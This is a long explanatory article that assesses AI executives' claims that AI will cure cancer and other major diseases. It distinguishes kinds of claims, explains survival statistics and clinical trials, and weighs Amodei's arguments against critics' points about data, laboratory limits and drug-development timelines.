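# Claims that AI companies will cure diseases and solve large social problems, and how to assess them

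## What have AI companies promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have said in essays, interviews and investor documents that AI will help cure cancer and most other serious diseases, and some have said when they expect this to happen. Patients, investors and governments have reason to ask how much of this to believe. The claims are hard to assess partly because speakers often use similar words to mean quite different things.

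The boldest recent promise comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 10 November 2026, the company began marketing its shares ahead of a stock market listing and released a video for prospective investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Taken literally, that sets a deadline of November 2036. Amodei was selling shares when he said it, which is a good reason to read the wording closely but doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

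### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI will cure cancer may be making any of four claims:

- *Contribution.* AI will play a real part in finding or testing treatments that cure people. One good drug would be enough to make this true.
- *Acceleration.* Cures will arrive much faster than they would have without AI. Checking this means estimating how fast medicine would have moved on its own, which nobody can observe.
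- *Deadline.* Named diseases will be gone, or nearly gone, by a stated date. Health statistics can settle this, provided somebody first decides what "gone" means.
- *Company.* The speaker's own firm will bring it about, as opposed to a rival, a drug maker or a university laboratory.

These claims range roughly from easy to very hard to fulfil. The company claim is the hardest because the outcome has to happen and the company has to deserve credit for it, although a firm can make a smaller claim, such as having found one useful molecule. Evidence that AI can contribute to an outcome is only weak evidence that the outcome will arrive by a given date, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the two as the same.

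Amodei's sentence in the video is a deadline claim. He also came close to making a company claim. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports him saying that whichever company handles the dangers well will also hold "the license to operate", because the public will trust it to deliver the benefits properly. He did not name the company, but the video was made to sell Anthropic shares, so viewers would understand him to mean Anthropic.

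Two weeks before the video, Anthropic's seven co-founders made a much weaker claim in their letter to investors, which accompanies the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the main passages. The founders believe AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine, potentially curing" a list of diseases that includes cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. They are firm about the acceleration but hedge on the cures and give no date, so this is an acceleration claim. Elsewhere the filing makes only a conditional claim, that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach".

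In the filing, Anthropic also makes a small claim that outsiders can check. It reports that it has started to make biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that "might have the potential to be developed into" a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". This is a contribution to research, still several steps from contributing to a cure. On the larger claim, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in her foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that Anthropic controls some outcomes directly and will succeed elsewhere "only by partnering with people, organizations, and governments". Medical outcomes surely fall mostly in the second group, since Anthropic does not run hospitals or approve drugs.

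Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known rival statement in a blog post of 23 September 2025. He wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to ..." Compute is computing power, and 10 gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The Independent also quotes his condition, that AI "stays on the trajectory that we think it will". Altman added that the same 10 gigawatts might instead be used to tutor every student on earth, and he argued for building more so that nobody would have to choose between the two. He had an interest in that conclusion. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* links the post to a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia.

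Altman's sentence commits him to very little. It includes a "maybe", gives no date, and refers only to working out how to cure a disease, which comes years before curing anybody. It is also hard to think of any observation that would refute him. The news site Transformer puts the power already available to AI data centres worldwide at an estimated 30 gigawatts, and cancer has not been cured, but Altman presumably meant 10 gigawatts devoted to the problem. His remark falls somewhere between contribution and acceleration.

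Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might one day help to cure all disease, maybe within a decade or so. This is the broadest claim discussed here, and it comes with a tentative deadline.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a much shorter timeline. According to TechSpot, he said in early November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health, including the treatment of diseases, within 12 to 18 months. That period ends around May 2028. His contribution claim has a date but no measurable target, because "significant strides" has no threshold.

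Politicians have made similar promises. In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced two government supercomputers and had to justify spending about $1 billion on them. He said the machines could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within "the next five or eight years" (Roytburg, 2025, *The U.S. just bet $1 billion*). Wright gave a date but set a lower goal than a cure, since patients with manageable cancer would still have the disease.

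Roytburg put Wright's claim to Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer programme and wants more public money for medical data. Ideker distinguished between the levels of the scale without being asked to. He said AI and big data could "absolutely" make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it. He then made a narrower forecast, that by 2030 doctors will be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment, and bet that designing new drugs in real time for patients whom no existing treatment helps would take longer. A forecast like this is far more useful than a slogan because it identifies which part of the problem will remain.

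### How the wording moved between 2024 and 2026

Amodei's earlier version was closer in style to Ideker's. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his long October 2024 essay on what might go well, is still the fullest statement of the case by anyone running an AI company. Its argument depends on the term "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

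The essay's "5-10 year clock" starts only when such a system exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He guessed that biology would then achieve in 5 to 10 years what human scientists would otherwise have achieved in 50 to 100. (The next section gives his reasons for expecting this speed-up.) He also set a separate goal for each disease.

| Disease | Goal in the 2024 essay | Limits Amodei noted |
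|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very difficult to reverse |
| Heart disease | Improved treatment | None stated; deaths had already fallen by over 50% |
| Mental illness | Most of it "can probably be cured" | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |

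In the 2026 video, the decade instead starts on the day Amodei spoke, and one phrase covers all four diseases. For heart disease, the promise grows from better treatment to disappearance. For Alzheimer's, the new wording conflicts with the old caveat, because if doctors can't reverse existing damage, even perfect prevention would leave many people living with the disease in 2036.

Amodei's date has barely moved. In 2024 he wrote that an aggressive timetable would deliver the whole list in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. If he now believes that powerful AI has arrived or is about to, the two statements are consistent. But someone who heard only the sentence in the video could not know that the forecast had depended on powerful AI, and if powerful AI comes late, only the 2026 forecast fails.

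Some intermediate versions came between the two. In August 2026, as Transformer reported, Amodei wrote on social media that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. He added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their "big promises". The following month, Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, summarised his prediction as AI "could help cure most diseases" in five to 10 years, but the words "could", "help" and "most" had gone by November.

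### What it means to cure a disease

A cure here means a treatment after which the disease is gone and does not return. Much of modern medicine instead controls a disease or prolongs life. HIV drugs suppress the virus for decades and let patients live nearly normal lives, but the virus usually comes back if they stop taking them. Wright's "manageable conditions" would be a success of this kind. Amodei himself points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months.

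Cancer is an especially awkward target for a single promise because the word covers over 200 different diseases, by Transformer's count. In all of them, cells multiply when they should not, but they differ in the tissue where they start, the genetic mutations that drive them and how they spread, so a drug that works against one may do nothing for another. Even the cells within one tumour carry different mutations, and a treatment that kills most of them can leave the resistant ones to grow back. Doctors already cure many patients, particularly when a surgeon can remove a tumour before it spreads. Further progress would probably lengthen the list of curable cancers rather than cure them all at once, and people would have to argue about how long the list must be before the promise counts as kept.

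Cancer doctors are cautious about the word "cure" because a few surviving cells, too few for any test to detect, can cause a relapse years later. After successful treatment they speak of remission, or of complete remission when tests find no sign of the disease. The usual statistic is therefore five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. This measure is convenient, but it includes patients who are very ill at five years and those who die in the sixth.

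A worse problem, which statisticians call lead-time bias, is that earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival even if nobody lives longer. Suppose 100 people have the same cancer, and it will kill them all at 70 whatever their doctors do. If doctors find the cancer when symptoms appear, at 67, all 100 die three years later, and five-year survival is 0%. If a scanner finds it at 64, they still die at 70, but that is six years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%.

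Scanning can also inflate five-year survival by finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Suppose 40 of 100 patients survive for five years, and a new scanner then adds 100 people with harmless growths, all of whom are alive five years later. Survival rises from 40% to 70%, because 140 of the 200 are alive, but the same 60 people have died. Early diagnosis is still useful, because it often lets doctors treat a cancer while they still can. But AI that reads scans could raise five-year survival in both of these ways, and a company could quote the rise in good faith.

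Two other measures are more reliable here. Incidence is the number of new cases per 100,000 people per year. The mortality rate is the number of deaths from the disease per 100,000 people per year. Statisticians adjust it for the population's age, because an ageing country would otherwise seem to be doing worse even as its medicine improved. In both scanner examples, the mortality rate does not change. Incidence is also useful but easier to misread, because it rises when doctors look harder for the disease.

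### How a treatment proves itself

A new drug normally passes through three phases of clinical trials before a regulator approves it. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a somewhat larger group, and phase 3 tests for benefit in hundreds or thousands of patients, typically against the best existing treatment or a placebo. Many drugs that look promising in the laboratory fail in these trials.

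Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome it measures. In cancer trials, the most convincing endpoint is death from any cause, because there is no doubt about whether it happened. Like other long-term outcomes, it takes a long time to measure. To learn whether a treatment keeps people in complete remission for five years, researchers have to wait five years, however quickly the drug was designed. They can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as a blood marker or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Surrogates can mislead, because a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

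For a treatment to be shown to produce five years of remission within Amodei's decade, before November 2036, the last trial patient must start by November 2031. Prevention trials can be slower still. Most healthy volunteers in an Alzheimer's trial would not have developed the disease soon, so researchers must follow a great many of them for years to see a difference. After approval, a drug takes more time to reach enough patients to change a national death rate.

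### Putting numbers on "relics of the past"

Amodei's 2024 target for cancer is the best available standard, because he chose it himself and it covers both deaths and new cases. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer. A 95% cut would leave about 9,400 deaths a week.

Amodei also wrote that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year for some decades, and concluded that human science alone was on course to eliminate most cancer this century. That rate supports his conclusion only loosely. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 78% between 2024 and 2100, which is "most", but a 95% fall would take about 148 years. A 95% fall in ten years would require the rate to drop by roughly 26% every year, starting now. If the rate barely changed for the first five years while trials ran, it would then have to drop by about 45% a year.

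Those figures are right for judging the deadline claim. The claim that AI will accelerate progress could be true with much smaller declines. If the cancer death rate kept falling by 6% a year, it would be falling three times as fast as it has historically, which would save an enormous number of lives, but more than half of today's rate would remain in 2036. Heart disease deaths had already halved without powerful AI, so a further decline would prove little unless it was steeper than the earlier one.

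The stated goal for Alzheimer's was prevention, so the measure should be the number of new cases. Success against mental illness is the hardest of the four to measure. Doctors diagnose depression and schizophrenia from symptoms and conversation, no scan or blood test can confirm that the illness has gone, and the number of recorded cases depends heavily on how many people seek help. A fair test would need repeated surveys of the whole population, with the same questions each time, and agreement beforehand on how long a recovery must last to count.

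## Is a shortage of intelligence what holds medicine back?

Amodei's forecast that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years depends on a view about what medicine lacks. A machine that supplies insight cheaply and in bulk should bring cures much sooner if the shortage is of insight, but most of its capacity will go unused if the shortage is of tissue samples, reliable measurements or money for unprofitable drugs.

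Amodei takes this problem more seriously than his later slogans suggest. *Machines of Loving Grace* contains a chain of fairly specific premises that a reader can accept or reject individually. He says his list of expected medical advances is "not based on any rigorous methodology".

### What extra intelligence is worth

Amodei starts from the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output that comes from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else then becomes the limit. He suggests five such limits:

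- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power buys little extra foresight.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what anyone may do to people.
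- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei thinks the first three limits matter most in biology, with human constraints coming in later, during clinical trials. His critics would accept most of this list but disagree with him about how quickly the limits can be overcome. He expects them to hold intelligence back heavily at first, until it finds ways around them, for instance by inventing a cell experiment that replaces a slow animal one, or an instrument that collects the missing data.

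### A few big discoveries

The next premise is Amodei's estimate that biology produces about one major discovery a year and that these few discoveries "arguably drive >50% of progress". Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. His examples include better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, CRISPR (a method of editing chosen genes in living organisms), the mRNA technology behind some of the COVID vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, re-engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back.

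This is plausible as history, but the numbers are impressions. Biological progress has no unit of measurement, so nobody can check whether one discovery a year produced more than half of it. A list drawn up in hindsight also leaves out the ordinary work that made each tool usable. Amodei himself notes that CRISPR needed constant improvement after its invention to reach the right cells and avoid editing the wrong genes.

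In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei in the biology magazine Asimov Press, McCarty adds that inventing tools like CRISPR depends on understanding how cells work, which depends on experiments. He also thinks small improvements could bring large gains, because the United States has more than 500,000 life science researchers and making a routine laboratory method even 10% faster could save them millions of hours a year.

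### Who made the discoveries, and why so late?

Amodei then makes what he calls his crucial claim, that big discoveries could come at ten times the present rate or more "if there were a lot more talented, creative researchers". He supports it with observations about who makes discoveries and when.

Amodei says that a tiny number of scientists make most major discoveries, and that often the same scientists do it repeatedly. He reads this as a sign of skill, since random search would spread the successes more widely. But we would also see repeated success if access to resources mattered most. A scientist with one famous result gets a bigger laboratory, stronger students and more favorable treatment from grant committees, all of which make a second famous result more likely. Both explanations are probably partly right. Separating them would require comparing equally able scientists who did and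 did not get the resources, and Amodei offers no such comparison.

Amodei's best example is CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. He writes that scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. On that account, a cleverer reader of the literature could have had the idea far sooner.

The history only partly supports Amodei's account. In 1987 researchers in Japan reported an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of a bacterium, but they did not know what it did. In 2005 three groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, a match nobody could have found before other scientists had sequenced those viruses. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and the gene-editing version followed in 2012. So for about 18 of the 25 years, biologists did not know they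 were looking at an immune system. Better minds might have shortened that period by guessing the function and testing it, but they would still have needed data that did not yet exist. The last seven years fit Amodei's account better, although they too required experiments.

If an AI system made a useful discovery from existing data alone, that would be stronger evidence for his view. The molecular machine that Anthropic says it found with Claude could be an early example if it works.

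Amodei also says mRNA vaccines came late because the scientific community did not support the idea. Katalin Karikó shared the 2023 Nobel Prize for the work. According to Applied Symbiotic Intelligence, an individual's newsletter, she persisted for some thirty years, during which she repeatedly lost grants and the University of Pennsylvania pushed her off the tenure track. This is odd evidence for a shortage of intelligence, because Karikó had the idea and the ability but lacked backers. AI might help in such cases, because a virtual researcher can pursue an unfashionable idea without needing a salary or a promotion, but somebody would still have to pay for the laboratory work.

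Amodei's remaining observation, that successful projects are often "scrappy" and not massively funded, does count in his favour. Karikó succeeded without much money, although it took her thirty years.

### Ten times faster, but not a hundred

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent of each other. Millions of copies of an AI system could therefore pursue them at the same time. He believes scientists could make hundreds of them if they were better at connecting existing biological knowledge. From this, he estimates a rate of discovery at least ten times today's, and he bases his forecast on that rate.

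Amodei doubts a hundredfold rate because some discoveries depend on each other and experiments take time. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds of experiments, each building on the last, and each round takes three months because the cells or animals need that long. The project takes three years however clever the researchers are, and so do a thousand such projects run side by side. To finish in one year, the AI would have to manage with four rounds or complete each round in a month. This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one.

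He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social constraints limit progress so tightly that smarter machines would add almost nothing. He takes this view seriously, and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising it. But he says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. That seems right, but it only shows that the effect is larger than zero, which is also consistent with a doubling of the pace.

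The 50% figure matters more here than Amodei suggests. If big discoveries produce half of all progress, ordinary work independently produces the rest, and AI speeds up only the discoveries tenfold, total progress rises to 5.5 times its old rate (half of ten plus half of one). Ten years then yield 55 years' worth of progress, just inside Amodei's range.

Suppose instead that the halves come in sequence, so that each advance takes six months to discover and six months to turn into something useful. AI cuts the first stage to about 18 days but doesn't change the second. The whole process then takes 6.6 months instead of 12, so it is only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years yield 18 years' worth of progress. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing that everything else "mostly follows" from the discoveries, and that AI would speed up the ordinary work too. If he is wrong about that, the tenfold figure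 fails even if he is right about everything else.

A company can copy software a million times, but running a million experiments in parallel takes a bench, materials and often living tissue for each one.

### The case that other things are scarcer

*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) makes the fullest opposing case. It argues that the main obstacles to curing cancer are poor data, bad incentives and badly designed institutions, and that today's narrower AI tools can already help where intelligence is lacking. Emilia Javorsky trained as a physician and has worked on clinical trials and startups. She is now a director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so she has as much reason to doubt its benefits as Amodei has to promote them.

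She begins with estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. Yet she says cancer deaths and drug approvals have hardly responded. In an interview with the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, she added that there are more trained scientists than lab benches and pipettes for them. This record counts against Amodei's expectation of a tenfold gain from having many more talented researchers, because the world did get many more researchers and saw no such gain.

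Javorsky overstates the stagnation. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by 2% a year, which amounts to a drop of a third over 20 years. The US regulator now approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s. Estimates of how fast knowledge doubles also measure the volume of publication more than understanding, and the effect of adding researchers of ordinary ability may be a poor guide to what a system more capable than any Nobel laureate could do. Still, results have grown far more slowly than effort. Either something other than brainpower was the limit, or the remaining problems are harder than the old ones. In either case, simply multiplying past progress by ten looks unsafe.

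Her second argument is that AI does best where the rules are complete and feedback is instant, as in chess, whereas biology has no short list of rules from which to calculate the rest. She accepts that AI could greatly accelerate mathematics and physics, and it has already solved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Javorsky claims that simulating one human body for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the Earth covered in processors. But predicting what a drug will do doesn't require simulating every atom, just as forecasting the weather doesn't require tracking every molecule of air. Without a short list of rules, AI must still learn biology from measurements, so the quality of those measurements matters a great deal.

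She says the quality of the data is bad. Hospitals' electronic records exist largely to support billing. Up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI trained on the literature would learn many errors. The United States has no national collection that links cancer patients' genetics, scans and outcomes in a form researchers can easily use.

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has spent his career in the drug industry, is even more pessimistic. Transformer quotes him as saying that the field has "piles and piles of data" but "We don't know how to clean this stuff up and categorize it", and that it may never be able to. The data is hard to use partly because scientists recorded results in paper notebooks and obsolete software, and left out details that later proved important. AI could transcribe the notebooks and perhaps spot inconsistencies between them, but it can't recover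 measurements that nobody took.

A column in Chemistry World says that "you cannot get more out of data than was present to start with." Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, found that drug-discovery data differ in quantity and character from data in other fields, and warned against separating the data from the hypothesis being tested. Amodei would dispute little of this. He once collected data on the proteins in cells, and he writes that even those large datasets were noisy and missed a lot.

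David Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, made a different complaint in March 2026. He said that general-purpose AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because their makers trained them on human language rather than "the language of chemistry, physics, and biology" (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He wants many narrow models, each built to predict one kind of thing. As the head of a drug company, Ricks has reason to defend his industry's expertise. He also has reason to speak well of specialised AI, because Lilly uses Google DeepMind's tools and has a partnership with it.

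Ricks's point about language may not last. Models have improved quickly since March, and a general model can operate a specialised one, much as a chemist does. Amodei also expects powerful AI to design better specialised tools. Ricks's other point is harder to answer. He said on a podcast in November 2025 that we might know 10% to 15% of human biology (Hudson, 2026, *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem*). Nobody can measure that share, but if he is even roughly right, most of what an AI would need to know is not in any text or database.

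Weak financial incentives can also keep drugs from reaching patients. Amodei argues that medical inventions, unlike supersonic flight, are usually adopted once somebody has developed them. Javorsky replies with the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020. Patients still cannot get it, and she blames economics. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so sales are low and few companies will pay for trials. Amodei's claim partly depends on counting only finished drugs, which leaves out promising ones that companies abandon for lack of profit. Halicin weakens the argument that AI's discoveries will become cures, though it doesn't show that AI can't make discoveries.

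In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who favours other approaches to AI, agrees with her about incentives but thinks she underrates the importance of better algorithms. He thinks beating cancer will take both economic reform and AI that reasons much better about biology. He has a point, because medicine may well lack intelligence as well as data and money, and evidence that the last two are scarce doesn't rule that out.

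### Could AI produce the missing data?

Amodei anticipated the objection about data. He writes that biologists commonly say AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make it better, and he calls this the most common misunderstanding of his view. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would do the whole job, which includes choosing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or by instructing human staff, inventing new ways to measure things, and collecting better data when the existing data are bad.

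This is a good reply to anyone who pictures a chatbot reading old papers. *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (2024), a letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, mocks in its title the idea that AI could fill the gaps with data it has made up. A virtual biologist would instead get its information from real cells. Laboratories can already do much of this at scale. *Beyond Representation* (Bunne and Regev, 2026) describes methods that measure cells in great detail under tens of thousands of perturbations, such as switching off particular genes. Regev has led research at the drug maker Genentech, so this is a view from inside the industry.

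Many working biologists answer that the speed of research then depends on living material. McCarty gives some figures. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but human cells divide about once a day. Ordering a single human gene costs several hundred dollars. Some of these limits can be eased. One marine bacterium divides every 9.4 minutes, and the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 to $0.10 between 2000 and 2024, though it stopped falling around 2020. A clever AI system might well find more such savings, but it could not make a human disease develop faster.

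Cancer adds its own difficulties, as Transformer explains. Doctors can sample a tumour to find out why it has stopped responding to a drug, but the sample shows only a few cells at one moment. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell evolve. Tumour cells in a dish are easier to watch, but they behave differently from those in a body, where the immune system and blood supply also affect them. Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will hit a bottleneck on questions that need "data that we can't scale". Javorsky made the same point about patients and tumour specimens to the Center for Humane Technology. An AI system that proposes a thousand times as many drugs does not increase the number of people available for trials, and the time trials take is another limit.

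Robots can't yet do all the laboratory work either. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biological research because it requires constant small decisions based on faint signals. They already do some repetitive tasks, including controlled tests on hundreds of tissue samples at once, but handling a wriggling mouse pup is much harder. McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, who then ran FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science and would gain from full automation. One of his laboratory's projects kept failing, and it took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film without being told to look for it.

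Fortune (2026) reports that even the president of Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, called real laboratory work "humbling".

Amodei's virtual biologist doesn't need robots, because it can instruct people, as a professor instructs graduate students. But then the number of people, animals and samples stays roughly the same. If laboratories can run only as many experiments as before, tenfold progress requires each experiment to be about ten times as useful on average. Some improvement is likely, since many experiments turn out to be redundant or badly designed, and Amodei mentions choosing better experiments as one way AI would help. No one knows whether the improvement could reach tenfold. It would probably be larger in cell biology, where experiments are short and machines can run many at once, than in research on diseases that take decades to develop.

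### What AlphaFold had that cancer research lacks

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best real case for testing these claims. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what can attach to it. Drug designers want to know the shape because many drugs work by fitting into a protein. Working out one structure in the laboratory could take a researcher years. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every human protein. One structural biologist quoted in Transformer felt that everything he had been working on was "just … done".

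Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. It beat decades of physics-based modelling, and two of its makers shared a Nobel Prize. The reasons for its success are less encouraging for efforts to cure disease in general.

DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection where scientists around the world had for decades deposited measured structures in a standard format. Chemistry World calls the result a triumph of pattern matching, and notes that researchers still do not understand the physics of folding well enough to make such accurate predictions from first principles. So AlphaFold partly refutes Javorsky's argument about rules, since it predicted structures without them, but strongly supports her argument about data.

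The task also had a defined output, the positions of a protein's parts in space, and the training set included those positions for every protein.

There was also a fair way to check the answers. In CASP, a regular contest, organisers ask teams to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the measurements. This secrecy helps prevent data leakage, in which test cases, or close relatives of them, get into the training data and make a model look better than it is. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026), an interview published by the AI laboratory Answer.AI, points out that avoiding leakage took a dedicated committee with real funding, and that most teams in biology have neither.

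| | Protein structure | Cancer research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Decades of measurements in one public database | Scattered records and samples that capture single moments |
| Output | A three-dimensional shape | Could be a drug, a vaccine, a cell therapy or a way to prevent the disease |
| Check | Comparison with unpublished laboratory measurements | Years of follow-up in patients; success in mice is a poor guide |

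Transformer notes that "there is no Cancer Data Bank," and cancer research, taken as a whole, also lacks a single defined output. Researchers can check their answers, but doing so is slow and expensive, and the quick substitute, testing in mice, is unreliable. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that over 90% of treatments that work in mice do nothing useful in people.

AI is already useful in the parts of cancer research that do meet all three conditions. Javorsky gives the example of mammograms, where developers have many images and know which patients turned out to have cancer. AI also predicts fairly well whether a new compound will be toxic, because chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects. Surgeons are starting to use AI to judge whether they have removed all of a tumour, which also relies on labelled images. It seems reasonable to expect the next gains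 in similar areas, and to expect them sooner where somebody has already paid to build the dataset. Some investors now look for companies that build these datasets first.

Estimates of how many breakthroughs like AlphaFold medicine needs vary enormously. Dubach quotes Hassabis, whose companies would build such systems, as saying that solving drug design will take "half a dozen more breakthroughs of that magnitude". Ricks estimated that predicting protein structure is perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problem in drug discovery. The two men may be counting different things, since one breakthrough could solve many problems. Amodei's tenfold rate would be more than enough to finish within a decade on Hassabis's count, but it would fall well short on Ricks's unless most of the problems turned out to be easy.

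The most ambitious attempt to repeat the success is the virtual cell, a computer model that would predict how a living cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. If it worked, scientists could run many experiments on a computer, and Amodei's hope that intelligence will find ways around slow biology would look much more plausible. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) describes several rival projects, including one at Biohub, the institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, but says that researchers are not close. The Brotman Baty Institute's *Virtual cells* argues that a virtual cell is possible, mainly because AlphaFold worked, but acknowledges that biologists do not yet know enough to model even individual properties of a cell.

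McCarty gives two examples of how hard biology is to predict. If a biologist puts a gene from a small plant into *E. coli*, nobody can reliably say without running the experiment whether the bacterium will make a working protein. When scientists deleted the gene for one important protein in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. A virtual cell would have to predict results like these, but its builders can train it only on completed experiments, which accumulate at the speed of ordinary laboratory work.

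## How much could AI shorten the road from an idea to an approved drug?

A company has to find a promising molecule and test it in cells and animals before it can begin the three phases of human trials. After the trials, it needs approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). OpenAI puts the whole path at 12 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the human trials. AI has so far helped most with the early steps, so the total time saved depends heavily on how much the trials can be shortened.

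### Where the years go

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, published a widely used breakdown in 2021. It covers drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four shares multiply to 7.9%, so regulators eventually approve about one in 13 of the drugs that enter human trials. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Cancer drugs do worse than average. Mahajan puts their failure rate at 95% in *AI After Drug Development*. He works for Noetik, a startup that uses AI to develop cancer therapies.

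Other time estimates differ, partly because they cover different stages. Schiller testified to a US Senate committee that it takes an average of nine years to get from the start of phase 1 to the application for approval, which excludes the review. Amodei uses seven to eight years for the whole regulatory pipeline.

Trials have also been getting slower. OpenAI reports that the average trial took 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 and 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018, even though laboratory tools for finding drugs, such as DNA sequencing, had improved greatly.

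### What tenfold faster discovery would save

In June 2026 Anthropic said that researchers using its Mythos 5 model had sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold, as HLTH (2026) reported. It is tempting to divide the whole 12 years by ten. Computer engineers have a standard formula for avoiding this mistake, called Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer:

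speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

Suppose discovery takes 5 years, and trials and review take 7, which is at the optimistic end of the estimates. Then p, discovery's share of the total time, is 5/12, or about 0.42. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.6, from 12 years to 7.5. Even instant discovery would leave 7 years. With discovery ten times faster, halving the time for trials and review would cut the total from 7.5 years to 4. That saves 3.5 years, compared with the 4.5 saved by faster discovery.

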